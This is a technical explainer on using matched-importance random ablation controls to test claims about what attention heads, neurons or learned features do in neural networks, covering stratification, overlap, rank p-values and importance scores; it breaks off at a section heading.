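# Random ablation at matched importance as a test of what a neural network component does

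## What ablation measures, and why importance confuses it

Ablation, also known as knockout, means switching off one part of a trained neural network, running the network again on the same inputs and measuring how its performance changes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes it as a way of finding which parts are essential to what a network does. Ablation is a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

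Researchers often use ablation to support a claim about what part of a neural network does, for example that a certain part of a language model copies words from earlier in the text. They remove the part, copying gets worse, and they conclude that the part did the copying. But some parts matter to nearly everything a network does, and removing one of those would also make copying worse. Random ablation at matched importance is meant to tell these cases apart. It compares the damage from removing the parts named in the claim with the damage from removing the same number of randomly chosen parts that matter just as much to the network in general.

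### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position on its own. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position and an MLP then combines them into a representation of the bridge. In transformers, "neuron" usually means one unit in the middle of an MLP, as it does in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), but it can also refer to a single dimension of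 any activation in a network.

Heads and MLPs add to the token's vector and do not overwrite it. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $a_i^l$ is the output of the attention heads and $f_i^l$ the output of the MLP. The running total is the residual stream. Since each head contributes its own term to the sum, a researcher can delete that term and leave the rest of the layer alone. Later layers then read the altered total, so the effect of a deletion spreads through the remainder of the network.

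After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers commonly score a behaviour by the log-probability of the correct token, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. The score is 0 if that probability is 1, and negative otherwise. It is measured in nats, and a drop of one nat reduces the correct token's probability to about 37 percent of its previous value.

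### Masks, budgets and importance scores

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can switch off separately, such as an attention head, a neuron, a piece of a weight matrix or a learned feature (a pattern of activity that a second training procedure has picked out). Ablating a component means replacing its output with zero, an average or some other uninformative value. A mask records whether each component is off in a given run. The budget is how much the researcher ablates in one run, usually counted in components. An importance score rates how much a component matters in general, and the researcher has to measure it separately from the claim being tested about the component's role.

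An imaginary model has six heads, and someone claims that heads 1 and 2 copy earlier words. On ordinary text, where copying plays little part, removing each head alone raises the model's error by 0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.02 nats for heads 1 to 6 respectively. These increases are the importance scores. The mask for the claim is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), where 0 means a head is switched off and 1 means it is left on, and its budget is two heads. On a copying task, this mask lowers the log-probability of the right word by one nat, from −0.5 to −1.5. Switching off heads 5 and 6 instead lowers it by less than 0.1 nats.

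This is weak evidence for the claim, because heads 5 and 6 have little effect on anything. Heads 3 and 4 make a fairer comparison, because their importance scores equal those of heads 1 and 2. If removing them also worsens copying by about one nat, the first result was generic damage, the harm that follows from removing any components of that importance. If removing them worsens copying by only 0.3 nats, the remaining 0.7 needs another explanation, which may be the claimed role.

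### Two explanations of one result

Published studies often follow the first half of this example. Researchers score every head for some role, remove the highest-scoring heads, and treat the drop in performance as confirmation. In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026), the score combines how strongly a head pushes towards an answer with how much it contributes to the output. Removing the six highest-scoring heads for correct positive classifications lowered F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by 0.014. Removing heads chosen by only one half of the score lowered F1 by 0.009 for one half and 0.007 for the other. The paper concludes that the score captures components with a measurable causal role.

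The drop shows that the heads have some causal effect, but it fits two accounts of what they do. They may do the job that the score describes, or they may matter to everything the model does. In the second case, the score has picked them out because heads with a large influence on the output tend to rank high on many scores. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, make the related point that ablating a head with several functions reveals that it is important but not which function it serves.

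A simple model shows where the confusion enters. Let $D(S)$ be the damage to the target behaviour from ablating a set of components $S$, and $G(S)$ the sum of their importance scores. Suppose that damage grows in proportion to importance, at a rate $b$, and that the named set $A$, the components that the claim is about, does an extra amount $c$ because of its role. The gap between the named set and a random set $R$ is then

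$$D(A) - D(R) = c + b\,[G(A) - G(R)].$$

Only $c$ is relevant to the claim. The second term is positive whenever the named components matter more in general than the random ones, and it can produce a large gap even if $c$ is zero. Drawing $R$ so that $G(R)$ equals $G(A)$ makes the second term zero. Damage in real networks is not exactly additive because components interact. This is one reason to repeat the comparison over a range of budgets.

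### Selectivity and importance: an experiment from 2018

Whether role scores and importance go together is partly an empirical matter, and Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, looked into it using image classifiers. They trained a small network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. Their units were single neurons in the first network and feature maps, the outputs of whole image filters, in the other two. For each unit they computed a class selectivity index,

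$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}},$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-max}$ its average activity for all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0 and a unit that responds to one class only scores 1. They then compared selectivity with the harm from ablating the unit, measured as the change in the network's loss (its error) on test images.

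How selectively a unit responds to one class, such as cats, turned out to be a poor guide to how much the network needs it. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, meaning that more selective feature maps tended to matter less, although nearly all of this negative relation came from the early layers. On ImageNet, removing highly selective feature maps did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues obtained similar results when they replaced the selectivity index with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes.

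However, they measured harm to the whole task, not to the class each unit preferred. A unit could be vital for recognising one class out of ten even if removing it barely changed the total loss, so the experiment does not settle whether selective units help the network recognise their preferred classes. It does show that role and importance scores can diverge, at least in these networks, and that a researcher cannot guess the relation between them in advance. Selectivity rose with depth in both convolutional networks, while ablation did more harm in early layers than in late ones. In a comparison that ignores layers, an effect of a component's position can therefore look like an effect of its role.

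### How many heads matter: an experiment from 2019

A year later Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, asked how many of its attention heads a trained transformer needs. They tested two models. The first was an English-to-French translation model with six layers and 16 heads in each attention block, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The second was BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they had trained further to judge how two sentences relate in meaning. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable $\xi_h$, set to 1 to keep the head on and 0 to switch it off.

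Removing one head at a time usually changed little. Of the 96 heads through which the translation model's encoder reads the source sentence, only eight caused a statistically significant change in BLEU, and four of those eight improved it. Michel and colleagues then removed heads cumulatively, a tenth of the total at each step, from the least important upwards. For this they needed an importance score that was quick to compute, and they used

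$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|,$$

the average steepness with which the loss $\mathcal{L}$ responds to a small change in the head's mask variable. The translation model lost up to 20 percent of its heads without noticeable harm and BERT up to 40 percent. Performance fell sharply beyond that. (Kadem and Zheng credit the paper with a figure of 70 to 90 percent for BERT, which does not match its results. The highest it gives is 60 percent, on a sentiment task.)

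Some heads did matter a great deal. In the last layer of the attention that links the translation model's decoder to its encoder, keeping only the best head lowered the BLEU score by more than 13 points from about 36. Importance also carried over from one dataset to another. When Michel and colleagues repeated the single-head removals on a second test set from a different domain, the effects on the two sets correlated at above 0.5 for both models, and they suggested that the most important heads are "universally" important. Each pair of test sets posed the same task, so the correlations are evidence that importance generalizes across kinds of text, not across tasks.

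Many studies compare their named heads with a control, the same number of heads drawn at random. If most heads hardly matter, removing a random set will usually do little damage, and removing almost any set of important heads will do more. In the encoder just described, four of the 96 heads did significant harm when removed. A random draw of five heads would miss all four about 80 percent of the time.

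Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model, by how much removing each one harmed a word-copying task, and took the top five. On fresh examples, removing one of these heads did 0.412 nats of damage on average, compared with 0.029 for heads drawn at random and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. Neither control matched heads on importance. Removing one of the same five heads also harmed simple arithmetic, where the average effect works out at about 0.27 nats, roughly two thirds of the effect on copying. The excess on copying was not clearly larger than random sets of heads would produce (p = 0.078), and it shrank in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Huang concluded that the effect was real but that its specificity to copying was not established.

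### The question that matching asks

The test is whether ablating components in the named set damages the target behaviour more than ablating other components of equal importance. If it does not, the ablation result is no reason to prefer the claimed role to general importance as an explanation. If it does, general importance as measured is not the whole explanation, though the claimed role may still be wrong.

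A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing the component impairs the behaviour. It is sufficient if acting on that component alone can produce the behaviour. It is specific to the behaviour if removing it harms that behaviour more than unrelated ones. Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, but does not settle whether it is sufficient. Conversely, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that changing a behaviour by acting on one set of components does not show that the model needs them, since other components may be able to produce the same change.

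Testing specificity requires a second measurement. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, measures the damage an ablation does to the target family of prompts and subtracts the largest damage it does to any other family. Removing one set of five heads from the language model Qwen2.5-7B did 1.875 nats of damage on clock arithmetic and at most 0.486 on the other families, a difference of about 1.39. This contrast is far clearer than the one for Huang's five heads, but Quirke still warns that the screen does not show why the heads matter. A careful study can combine this subtraction, which compares behaviours for a fixed set of heads, with matching on importance, which compares sets of components on a fixed behaviour.

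No published paper appears to set out the whole matched comparison as one named procedure, so it isn't a standard protocol. Its parts come from separate lines of work. Morcos and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of units removed, averaged over ten random orders of removal. Michel and colleagues supplied masks and an importance score that takes little compute. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares heads ranked by role with equal numbers of random heads, at every budget from zero to half of the model's heads, and Huang adds matching by layer. The closest published wording of the whole idea is in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), a study of whether language models' explanations reuse the computation behind their answers. In that study, the evidence from a small set of influential components fails if other components, matched on "layer, kind and generic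 importance", recover as much of the effect.

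## How the sweep is built

The sweep compares a named set with matched random sets at several budgets. The steps below combine practices from several studies.

1. Choose the named set on discovery data, and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Score the importance of every component on separate data, in which the target behaviour plays little part.
3. Sort the components by score and cut the list into strata.
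4. Choose a series of budgets. For each budget $k$, count how many of the $k$ named components lie in each stratum, and draw many random masks with the same counts from the components outside the named set.
5. Ablate the named components, and then each random set in turn, with the same intervention.
6. Record the target behaviour on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in choosing the named set or scoring importance.
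7. At each budget, subtract the average damage of the random sets from the damage of the named set, and count how many random sets did at least as much damage.

Choosing the named set and testing it require different data. If a researcher takes noisy measurements of 144 heads and keeps the five highest, some of the five probably owe their place to noise, and they will look more important than they are when tested on the same examples. Huang split 200 copying examples in half before measuring any head, then chose heads on one half and tested them on the other. The head rankings from the two halves were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.974), so noise mattered little in that case. *ObserverBench* (2026) is stricter. It ranks all 784 heads of a model by where they attend, ablates only the top 32 on a separate set of prompts, keeps eight of those, and tests the eight against control heads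 on 256 further prompts.

Importance must also be measured on separate data because scores taken from the target behaviour would already include the role effect. Matching on those scores would remove the effect the test is meant to detect. The next section compares the available scores.

When the budget is smaller than the named set, the researcher must choose which named components to ablate. One option is to follow a ranking. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) did this in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, a study of attention heads in models that read both images and text. They took the top 20, 40, 60, 100, 140 and 160 heads and compared each group with random heads. Another option is to ablate random subsets of the named set. Either way, the researcher can pair each named component with a control from the same stratum and add the controls in the same order as the named components.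 Each control set then produces a complete curve and matches the composition of the named components at every budget.

The sweep takes one pass over the held-out data for each set at each budget. With 250 random sets plus the named set at each of six budgets, that makes 1,506 passes. Huang avoided nearly all of this computation by ablating each head once, storing the 144 results and drawing 1,000 random sets of five from them. This works for measuring the average effect of single heads, but it can't show the effect of ablating several heads together, which is what a sweep over budgets measures.

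### The estimand

An estimand is the quantity that a study sets out to estimate. Here it is the difference in expected damage between named and other components, at a fixed budget and within a fixed stratum, averaged over the strata:

$$\tau(k) = \sum_s w_s \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[D(M) \mid M \subseteq A \cap C_s,\ |M| = k\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D(M) \mid M \subseteq C_s \setminus A,\ |M| = k\big] \Big).$$

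As before, $A$ is the named set and $D$ is the damage. The set $C_s$ contains all components in stratum $s$, and $M$ is a random set. The first expectation averages over sets of $k$ named components from the stratum, and the second averages over sets of $k$ other components from the same stratum. The weight $w_s$ is the share of the named set in stratum $s$.

Small strata often hold too few components to fill a mask on their own, so in practice each mask mixes the strata. It takes $k_s = w_s k$ components from stratum $s$, rounded to whole numbers, and the sweep estimates

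$$\Delta(k) = \mathbb{E}[D(A_k)] - \mathbb{E}[D(R_k)],$$

where $A_k$ is a set of $k$ named components with this composition and $R_k$ is a random set of other components with the same composition. If damage simply adds up, $\Delta(k)$ equals $\tau(k)$. If components interact, the two can differ. $\Delta(k)$ then fits a claim about the whole set better, because it ablates named components from different strata together.

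### A worked example

Suppose a model has 144 heads, 40 of them important. Removing any one important head raises the loss on the target behaviour by 0.10 nats, and removing any one of the other 104 raises it by 0.01. Each head's importance score equals this increase. The increases add when several heads are removed, and they don't depend on what a head does. Someone claims that 20 of the heads, 16 important and four unimportant, have a certain role.

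The average effect of a named head is (16 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.01) / 20 = 0.082 nats. The other 124 heads, 24 important and 100 unimportant, average (24 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.01) / 124 = 0.027 nats. The average for named heads is three times as large, and a control of random heads would show the same gap, but only because 80 percent of the named heads are important, compared with 19 percent of the others. Within each stratum, named and unnamed heads have the same effect, 0.10 nats for important heads and 0.01 for unimportant ones, so $\tau(k)$ is zero at every budget.

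Now change one number. Each of the 16 important named heads costs 0.15 nats on the target behaviour, while its importance score on ordinary text stays at 0.10. The average for the named set rises to 0.122 nats. Random sets with 16 important and four unimportant heads still average 0.082, so a role effect of 0.040 nats per head survives the matching. A control that ignored importance would have put the effect at 0.095, more than twice as much. The total damage in nats at three budgets is:

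| Heads ablated | Named set | Random sets matched on importance | Random sets matched on number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (4 important in the named set) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 10 (8 important) | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 20 (16 important) | 2.44 | 1.64 | 0.55 |

The estimate also depends on how the strata are weighted. In this example, the role effect is 0.05 nats for important heads and zero for unimportant ones. Weighting the strata by the named set's composition gives 0.040 nats, and weighting them equally gives 0.025. Researchers usually want the 0.040 figure, because it describes the heads that the claim is about.

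Real scores vary within a stratum, and the named heads may be near its top. If the 16 important named heads averaged 0.11 and the other 24 averaged 0.093, generic damage would still add about 0.27 nats to the gap at a budget of 20. Narrower strata reduce this leftover difference. A researcher can check for it by comparing the average importance scores of the named and random sets.

### What to match, and what each match rules out

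A control can share several properties with the named set, including importance. Each shared property rules out a different rival explanation of the damage.

| Shared property | Rival explanation that it rules out |
|---|---|
| Number of components | Removing any $k$ components would do this |
| Layer | Removing any components from these layers would do this |
| Module type | Heads, neurons and other kinds of component differ in how much their removal disrupts |
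| Weight norm (the overall size of a component's weights) | Components with large output weights write more into the residual stream |
| Activation size | The ablation took away more signal |
| Importance | Removing any components that matter this much in general would do this |

Researchers often match random controls by layer. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for the few heads that let a model copy earlier text, and compared them with equal numbers of other heads from the same layers. This rules out an effect of depth, but the identified heads could still be the most important ones in their layers. Layer-matched controls can also include heads with the same role. In OLMoE, a language model with 256 heads, removing the four identified heads lowered copying accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the matched random heads. Xu attributes the small difference to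 other copying-related heads in those layers. If that is right, the difference is smaller than the full effect of the role, because the identified set left out some of the heads involved in copying.

In many recent models, several attention heads share one set of keys and values, which help determine what a head reads from other positions. *ObserverBench* takes each control head from the same layer and sharing group as the head it replaces. It also matches the two heads on output size and on how specifically they attend, but not on the effects of ablation.

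Counting learned features can be misleading because some are far more active than others. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore measures the budget in activation size. It adds random features one at a time until their combined contribution to the residual stream is about as large as that of the named features. The two sets may contain different numbers of features, but removing either one takes away roughly the same amount of signal.

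The choice of which property to match can change the result considerably. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a study of the language model Gemma 4 31B, removing one attention head did 2.8 times as much damage as removing control heads with similar activation size, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads with a similar output weight norm. The smaller ratio doesn't establish that output weights explain the damage. In a joint regression across all 32 heads of that layer, none of the four properties tested, including weight norm, clearly predicted the damage from ablation, and together they accounted for only 15 percent of its variation.

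### Balanced masks are not matched controls

The word "stratified" has another meaning in work that estimates the effects of single heads from random masks. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablate many random groups of heads and use the results to infer which heads a task depends on. If they switch off each head independently with a fixed probability, some heads are off more often than others by chance. Their "stratified" masks correct this by switching off every head in about the same number of runs, which made the estimates more stable. Quirke used 256 stratified masks with 32 heads off in each, and also ran 1,024 masks with eight heads off to check the effects of switching off so many heads at once.

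These masks balance how often each head is off, regardless of its importance. In the 144-head example, 72 masks of 20 heads each can switch off every head exactly ten times. The average mask would contain between five and six important heads, whereas the named set contains 16. Comparing the named set with these masks would reintroduce the difference in importance that the strata are meant to remove.

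### Overlap

The comparison works only if each stratum contains components both inside and outside the named set, a condition statisticians call overlap. In the 144-head example, 24 important heads remain outside the named set, enough to supply 16 controls. If the named set contained all 40 important heads, no heads of similar importance would be left for comparison. Any extra damage could then come from the heads' role or from their importance, and drawing more random sets would not show which.

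A sweep can also run out of matching controls partway through. Suppose the named set has 30 important heads and ten unimportant ones, and only ten important heads are available as controls. Three quarters of the heads in every mask must be important, so the budget cannot exceed 13. Even at 12, each random set must use nine of the same ten important heads, which makes the sets nearly identical. At a budget of eight, each set needs only six important heads, and there are 210 ways to choose them. The simplest remedy is to stop the sweep while the random sets still vary.

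If a stratum has too few controls, a researcher can take some from a neighbouring stratum. Kadir and Sonntag divided the heads of each layer into fifths by how much they attend to images, and when a fifth had no controls left, they took controls from the nearest fifth in the same layer. This is reasonable when neighbouring strata are similar. It would be useless in the 144-head example because the nearest controls are a tenth as important as the heads they would replace.

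Another approach is to drop the named components that have no close match. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) does this for features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into learned features. It matches one group of features with others that are active about equally often, and sets a caliper, the largest difference allowed between two matched features. Before matching, the groups differed in frequency by 0.715 standard deviations. A caliper of 20 percentile points reduced this to 0.165 and kept 86 percent of the features in the first group. A caliper of five points reduced it to 0.034 but kept only 55 percent. The conclusion then applies only to the features that remain, so researchers who drop components should list them. In an ablation study, the dropped components are likely to be the most important members of the named set.

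In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ablated 512 of a model's 1,920 heads. In some late layers, more than half of the heads belonged to the named set, so there were too few others to serve as controls. For those layers, they used the heads that scored lowest on the measure defining the set as controls, even if some of them were named heads. In a layer with 24 named heads out of 40, eight of the 24 controls would be named heads too. This overlap tends to make the two conditions look more alike, and the controls in those layers are no longer random.

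If the top stratum has no controls, the researcher can restrict the claim to the strata that do. The researcher can also fit a line relating damage to importance among the controls and extend it upwards, but this assumes that the trend continues where there are no data to check it. Otherwise, the researcher has to report that the study cannot separate role from importance for components in the top stratum.

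### One random draw is not a control

Removing different random sets with the same composition can have very different effects. In Pythia 1B, a language model with 128 heads, Xu removed 11 random heads from the same layers as the named ones. Accuracy on the copying task rose from 4.05 percent with every head on to 36.05 percent. Eight more random draws averaged 8.02 percent and ranged from 0.65 to 28.30 percent. Xu tested several explanations for the jump but found no consistent one. In another model, OLMo 1B, eight draws all fell between 0.75 and 1.95 percent, close to the intact model's 1.00 percent.

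A single draw would have been adequate in OLMo 1B but badly misleading in Pythia 1B, and one draw can't show which is the case. Xu considers one draw sufficient when its effect is small and in the expected direction, and recommends at least five otherwise. But a single draw in Pythia 1B could easily have landed near 4 percent and hidden the spread.

The spread across random sets depends on the intervention as well as the model. Kadir and Sonntag tested the same kinds of random head sets in two ways. When they stopped the heads from attending to the image, the scores of 250 random sets had a standard deviation of only 0.007. When they forced the heads to attend to one part of the image, individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84. They point out that two earlier studies of such heads had each relied on a single random set.

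### The rank p-value

With many random sets, a researcher can see where the named set falls among them. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as much damage as the named set, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

If the named set were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the $R + 1$ places in the ranking. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(R+1)$, which occurs when the named set ranks above every random set. This minimum is 0.048 for 20 draws, 0.004 for 250 and 0.001 for 1,000. With five draws it is 0.17, too high to meet the usual 0.05 threshold.

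Some software reports $b/R$ instead, which is zero when no random set matches the named one. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows that this understates p-values by about $1/R$ and makes false positives more frequent. Zeros are especially harmful when a researcher tests many sets, because a correction that multiplies p-values leaves them at zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that $(b+1)/(R+1)$ is exact under certain conditions, including that no draw repeats another or the original. Repeats are rare when millions of masks are possible but common when overlap is poor.

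The result also depends on whether the random sets may include the components being tested. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested four circuits, which are small subnetworks proposed to perform particular tasks. They compared each one with 100 random circuits of the same size. A circuit passed if removing it did more harm than removing the random circuit in at least 90 percent of the comparisons. All four passed when they built the random circuits only from parts outside the proposed circuit. When they drew from the whole model, three passed and the circuit for predicting variable names in code documentation failed.

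Both control pools are useful, but excluding the named components gives a cleaner estimate of the gap, because components that appear in both the named and control sets shrink it. In the version of the 144-head example with a real role effect, the gap at a budget of 20 is 0.80 nats when the controls exclude the named heads and 0.48 nats when they may include them.

However, excluding the named heads from the control pool can cause false positives when calculating the p-value. If every random set takes 16 of the same 24 important heads, any two sets share between ten and eleven heads on average, so their damage varies less than that of sets with no heads in common. If the 40 important heads differ in damage only by chance, not because of their role, the named set would exceed the 95th percentile of these controls about 23 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Drawing the controls from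 all 40 important heads removes this bias. The bias is small when the named set is a small part of each stratum, but when it is a large part, it is safer to estimate the gap with the pool that excludes the named heads and calculate the p-value with the full pool.

### Testing many sets

Testing several named sets raises the chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Shi and colleagues used it when testing the individual connections of a circuit. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It multiplies the smallest of $m$ p-values by $m$, the next smallest by $m - 1$ and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match.

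Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads. With 20 random draws, the smallest possible p-value after correction would have been 12 × 0.048 = 0.57, so no set could have passed, however much damage ablating it did. They ran 250 draws for two of the sets. Both beat every control, and each had an adjusted p-value of 0.048. With $m$ tests, a corrected p-value can reach the 0.05 threshold only if each test has at least $20m - 1$ draws, which is 239 for 12 sets and 2,879 for testing each of 144 heads separately.

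A sweep over six budgets also involves six tests for each named set, although the results are closely related. If each control set has its own complete curve, a researcher can use a single test instead, by averaging the damage over all the budgets for the named set and each control set, then ranking the averages.

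## Choosing the importance score

Different ways of computing an importance score can rank the same components differently. The table gives common formulas and how much computation each would need in the 144-head model. One pass means running the model once over all the text used for scoring.

| Score | Formula for head $h$ | Cost for 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | $\lVert W_O^h \rVert_F$ | No passes |
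| Activation size | $\mathbb{E}_x \lVert a_h(x) \rVert_2$ | One pass |
| Gradient attribution | $\mathbb{E}_x \left\lvert (\tilde{a}_h - a_h(x)) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial a_h} \right\rvert$ | One forward and one backward pass |
| Single ablation | $\mathbb{E}_x[\mathcal{L}(x; h \text{ off}) - \mathcal{L}(x)]$ | 145 passes |
| Shapley value | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[D(P_h \cup \{h\}) - D(P_h)]$ | $2^{144}$ passes exactly, or roughly 140,000 for an estimate from 1,000 random orders |

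Here $a_h(x)$ is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream on input $x$, and $W_O^h$ is the weight matrix that produces this vector in the head's last step. The value $\tilde{a}_h$ replaces the head's output in an ablation. In the last row, $\pi$ is a random order of the heads, and $P_h$ is the set of heads before $h$ in that order. As before, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $D$ is the damage.

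### Weight norm and activation size

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A head with large output weights can write large vectors, but how much it writes also depends on its inputs. The scale of $W_O^h$ is also partly arbitrary, because the head multiplies its inputs by another matrix, $W_V^h$, before applying $W_O^h$. Doubling $W_V^h$ and halving $W_O^h$ would halve the score without changing the network's behaviour. The norm of the product of the two matrices does not have this problem.

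Activation size measures how much the head writes on real inputs, but a head that writes the same large vector every time scores high even though replacing its output with the average would change nothing. For that kind of ablation, the output's typical distance from its average is a better measure. Neither the weight norm nor the activation size reflects how much later layers use the head's output.

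The two scores can lead to very different controls. In *Borrowed Geometry*, part of a language model controlled a simulated robot. Removing one of the 32 heads in a layer lowered the robot's success rate from 63.3 to 10.0 percent, a drop of 53.3 points. The three heads closest to it in activation size caused an average drop of 18.9 points when removed one at a time, and the three closest in output weight norm caused an average drop of 45.6. Dividing 53.3 by these averages gives the paper's ratios of 2.8 and 1.2. A matched comparison estimates the excess over the controls, which was 34.4 points when matching on activation size and 7.7 when matching on output weight norm.

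Ablating a head in that layer caused an average drop of 25.9 points, so one score picked controls that mattered less than average and the other picked controls that mattered more. Two of the three heads matched on weight norm caused a larger drop than the named head. The third caused a drop of only about 20 points, so swapping one control for another would change the average a lot. Each success rate comes from 30 attempts, so 7.7 points is little more than two attempts. The choice of score changed the estimate, but three controls are too few to show which score is better.

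Activation size is a common choice for matching learned features. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* to study features that respond to a single word and its variants. They removed each feature's contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in the word's logit, the raw score the model turns into a probability. As controls, they removed random features from the same autoencoder with average activity within a factor of two of the single-word feature's. Removing the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and autoencoder. The difference held even among the quarter of features with the weakest activity.

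Matching the controls on activity makes it unlikely that removing single-word features does more damage simply because they are more active. But removing the controls had almost no effect. In one set of autoencoders for the model Gemma-2-2B, removing a control changed the word's logit by a median of −0.00006, compared with −0.0024 for a single-word feature. Two features can be equally active while one affects the prediction far less, so these controls don't show how much of the difference comes from general importance.

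### Gradients and single ablations

Gradient attribution estimates the effect of ablating a head without running the ablation. It multiplies the change that ablation would make to the head's output by the slope of the loss with respect to that output. When the replacement value is zero, this is the score Michel and colleagues used. Taking the absolute value on each input measures influence in either direction. Without it, the formula estimates average damage, so a head that helps on some inputs and hurts on others can score near zero.

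The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the head goes from on to off. This can fail badly when the model is very confident, because the loss is then nearly flat around the current output. The slope is therefore close to zero, even if removing the head would change the answer.

Single ablation measures the effect directly and takes one pass per component. That is manageable for 144 heads but not for learned features, which number 425,984 in the Gemma-2-2B autoencoders just mentioned. A common compromise is to use gradients to choose which components to ablate. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, did this to study how Qwen3-14B, a language model with 1,600 heads, assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. At each decision, Saha Roy measured exact ablation effects only for 40 heads picked by gradient attribution and the 16 that had ranked highest overall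 up to that point. Saha Roy found the gradient scores only moderately faithful to the exact effects, and so tested every set of heads by direct intervention.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, propose a score that needs only forward passes. It measures how strongly a component's output affects what later parts of the network respond to. For the effect of component $k$ on a later attention head, the score is

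$$\mathrm{std}_s\, \langle X_q, c_{ks} \rangle_{QK}.$$

The head at position $q$ gives every earlier position $s$ an attention score, and the angle brackets contain the part of that score from $c_{ks}$, the output of component $k$ at position $s$. The standard deviation across positions matters because adding the same amount to every attention score leaves the attention pattern unchanged. For a later MLP, the importance score is the size of the input that the component sends to the MLP's neurons. The researchers then add up the importance scores over all later heads or all later MLPs.

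To check the scores, Chen and colleagues computed them on 1,000 sentences for five Pythia models of different sizes. They then removed a component's output from the input to all later attention heads, or to all later MLPs, and measured the rise in prediction error on 200 other sentences. Within layers, the rank correlation between the score and this rise averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs, depending on the model.

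These correlations are high for a score that takes so little compute, but they probably overstate how useful it is for matching. The test covered about five components per layer, chosen to span the range of scores. Components with very different scores are easier to rank than those with similar scores, and matching requires components whose importance really is similar. Each removal also cut only one route by which a component affects the output, whereas an ordinary ablation cuts them all.

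In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also found that a large contribution does not imply a large causal effect. They traced GPT-2 small's answers back through the network on prompts where the model has to work out which of two names comes next. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit on these prompts, and nearly as much on similar prompts without a repeated name, where the task did not arise. Heads that earlier experiments had shown to be causally involved in the task lost much of their credit on the second set of prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first-layer components act like a constant added to every prediction.

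### Shapley values

Single ablation can miss components that duplicate each other. Suppose two heads do the same job, so removing either one does no damage but removing both raises the loss by one nat. Single ablation gives each head a score of zero. Backup heads, which take over only when another head is off, can score low for the same reason.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's gains among its members, gives each of the two heads 0.5 nats. A head's Shapley value is the damage it adds when the heads are switched off one by one, averaged over all possible orders. Whichever of the two heads is switched off second adds the whole nat, and each is second in half the orders. The values of all the heads add up to the damage from ablating all of them.

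Calculating exact Shapley values for 144 heads would take about $2 \times 10^{43}$ passes, so researchers have to sample the orders in which heads are removed. The bigger drawback for a sweep is that most of the average comes from badly damaged networks. A head is equally likely to be anywhere in the order, so more than 20 other heads are already off in 85 percent of cases. A sweep that stops at 20 heads tests much more intact networks. Averaging only over small sets of removed heads gives a more relevant score, though it is no longer a Shapley value. Coefficients fitted to random masks estimate a similar average with less compute.

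### Scoring on the target task

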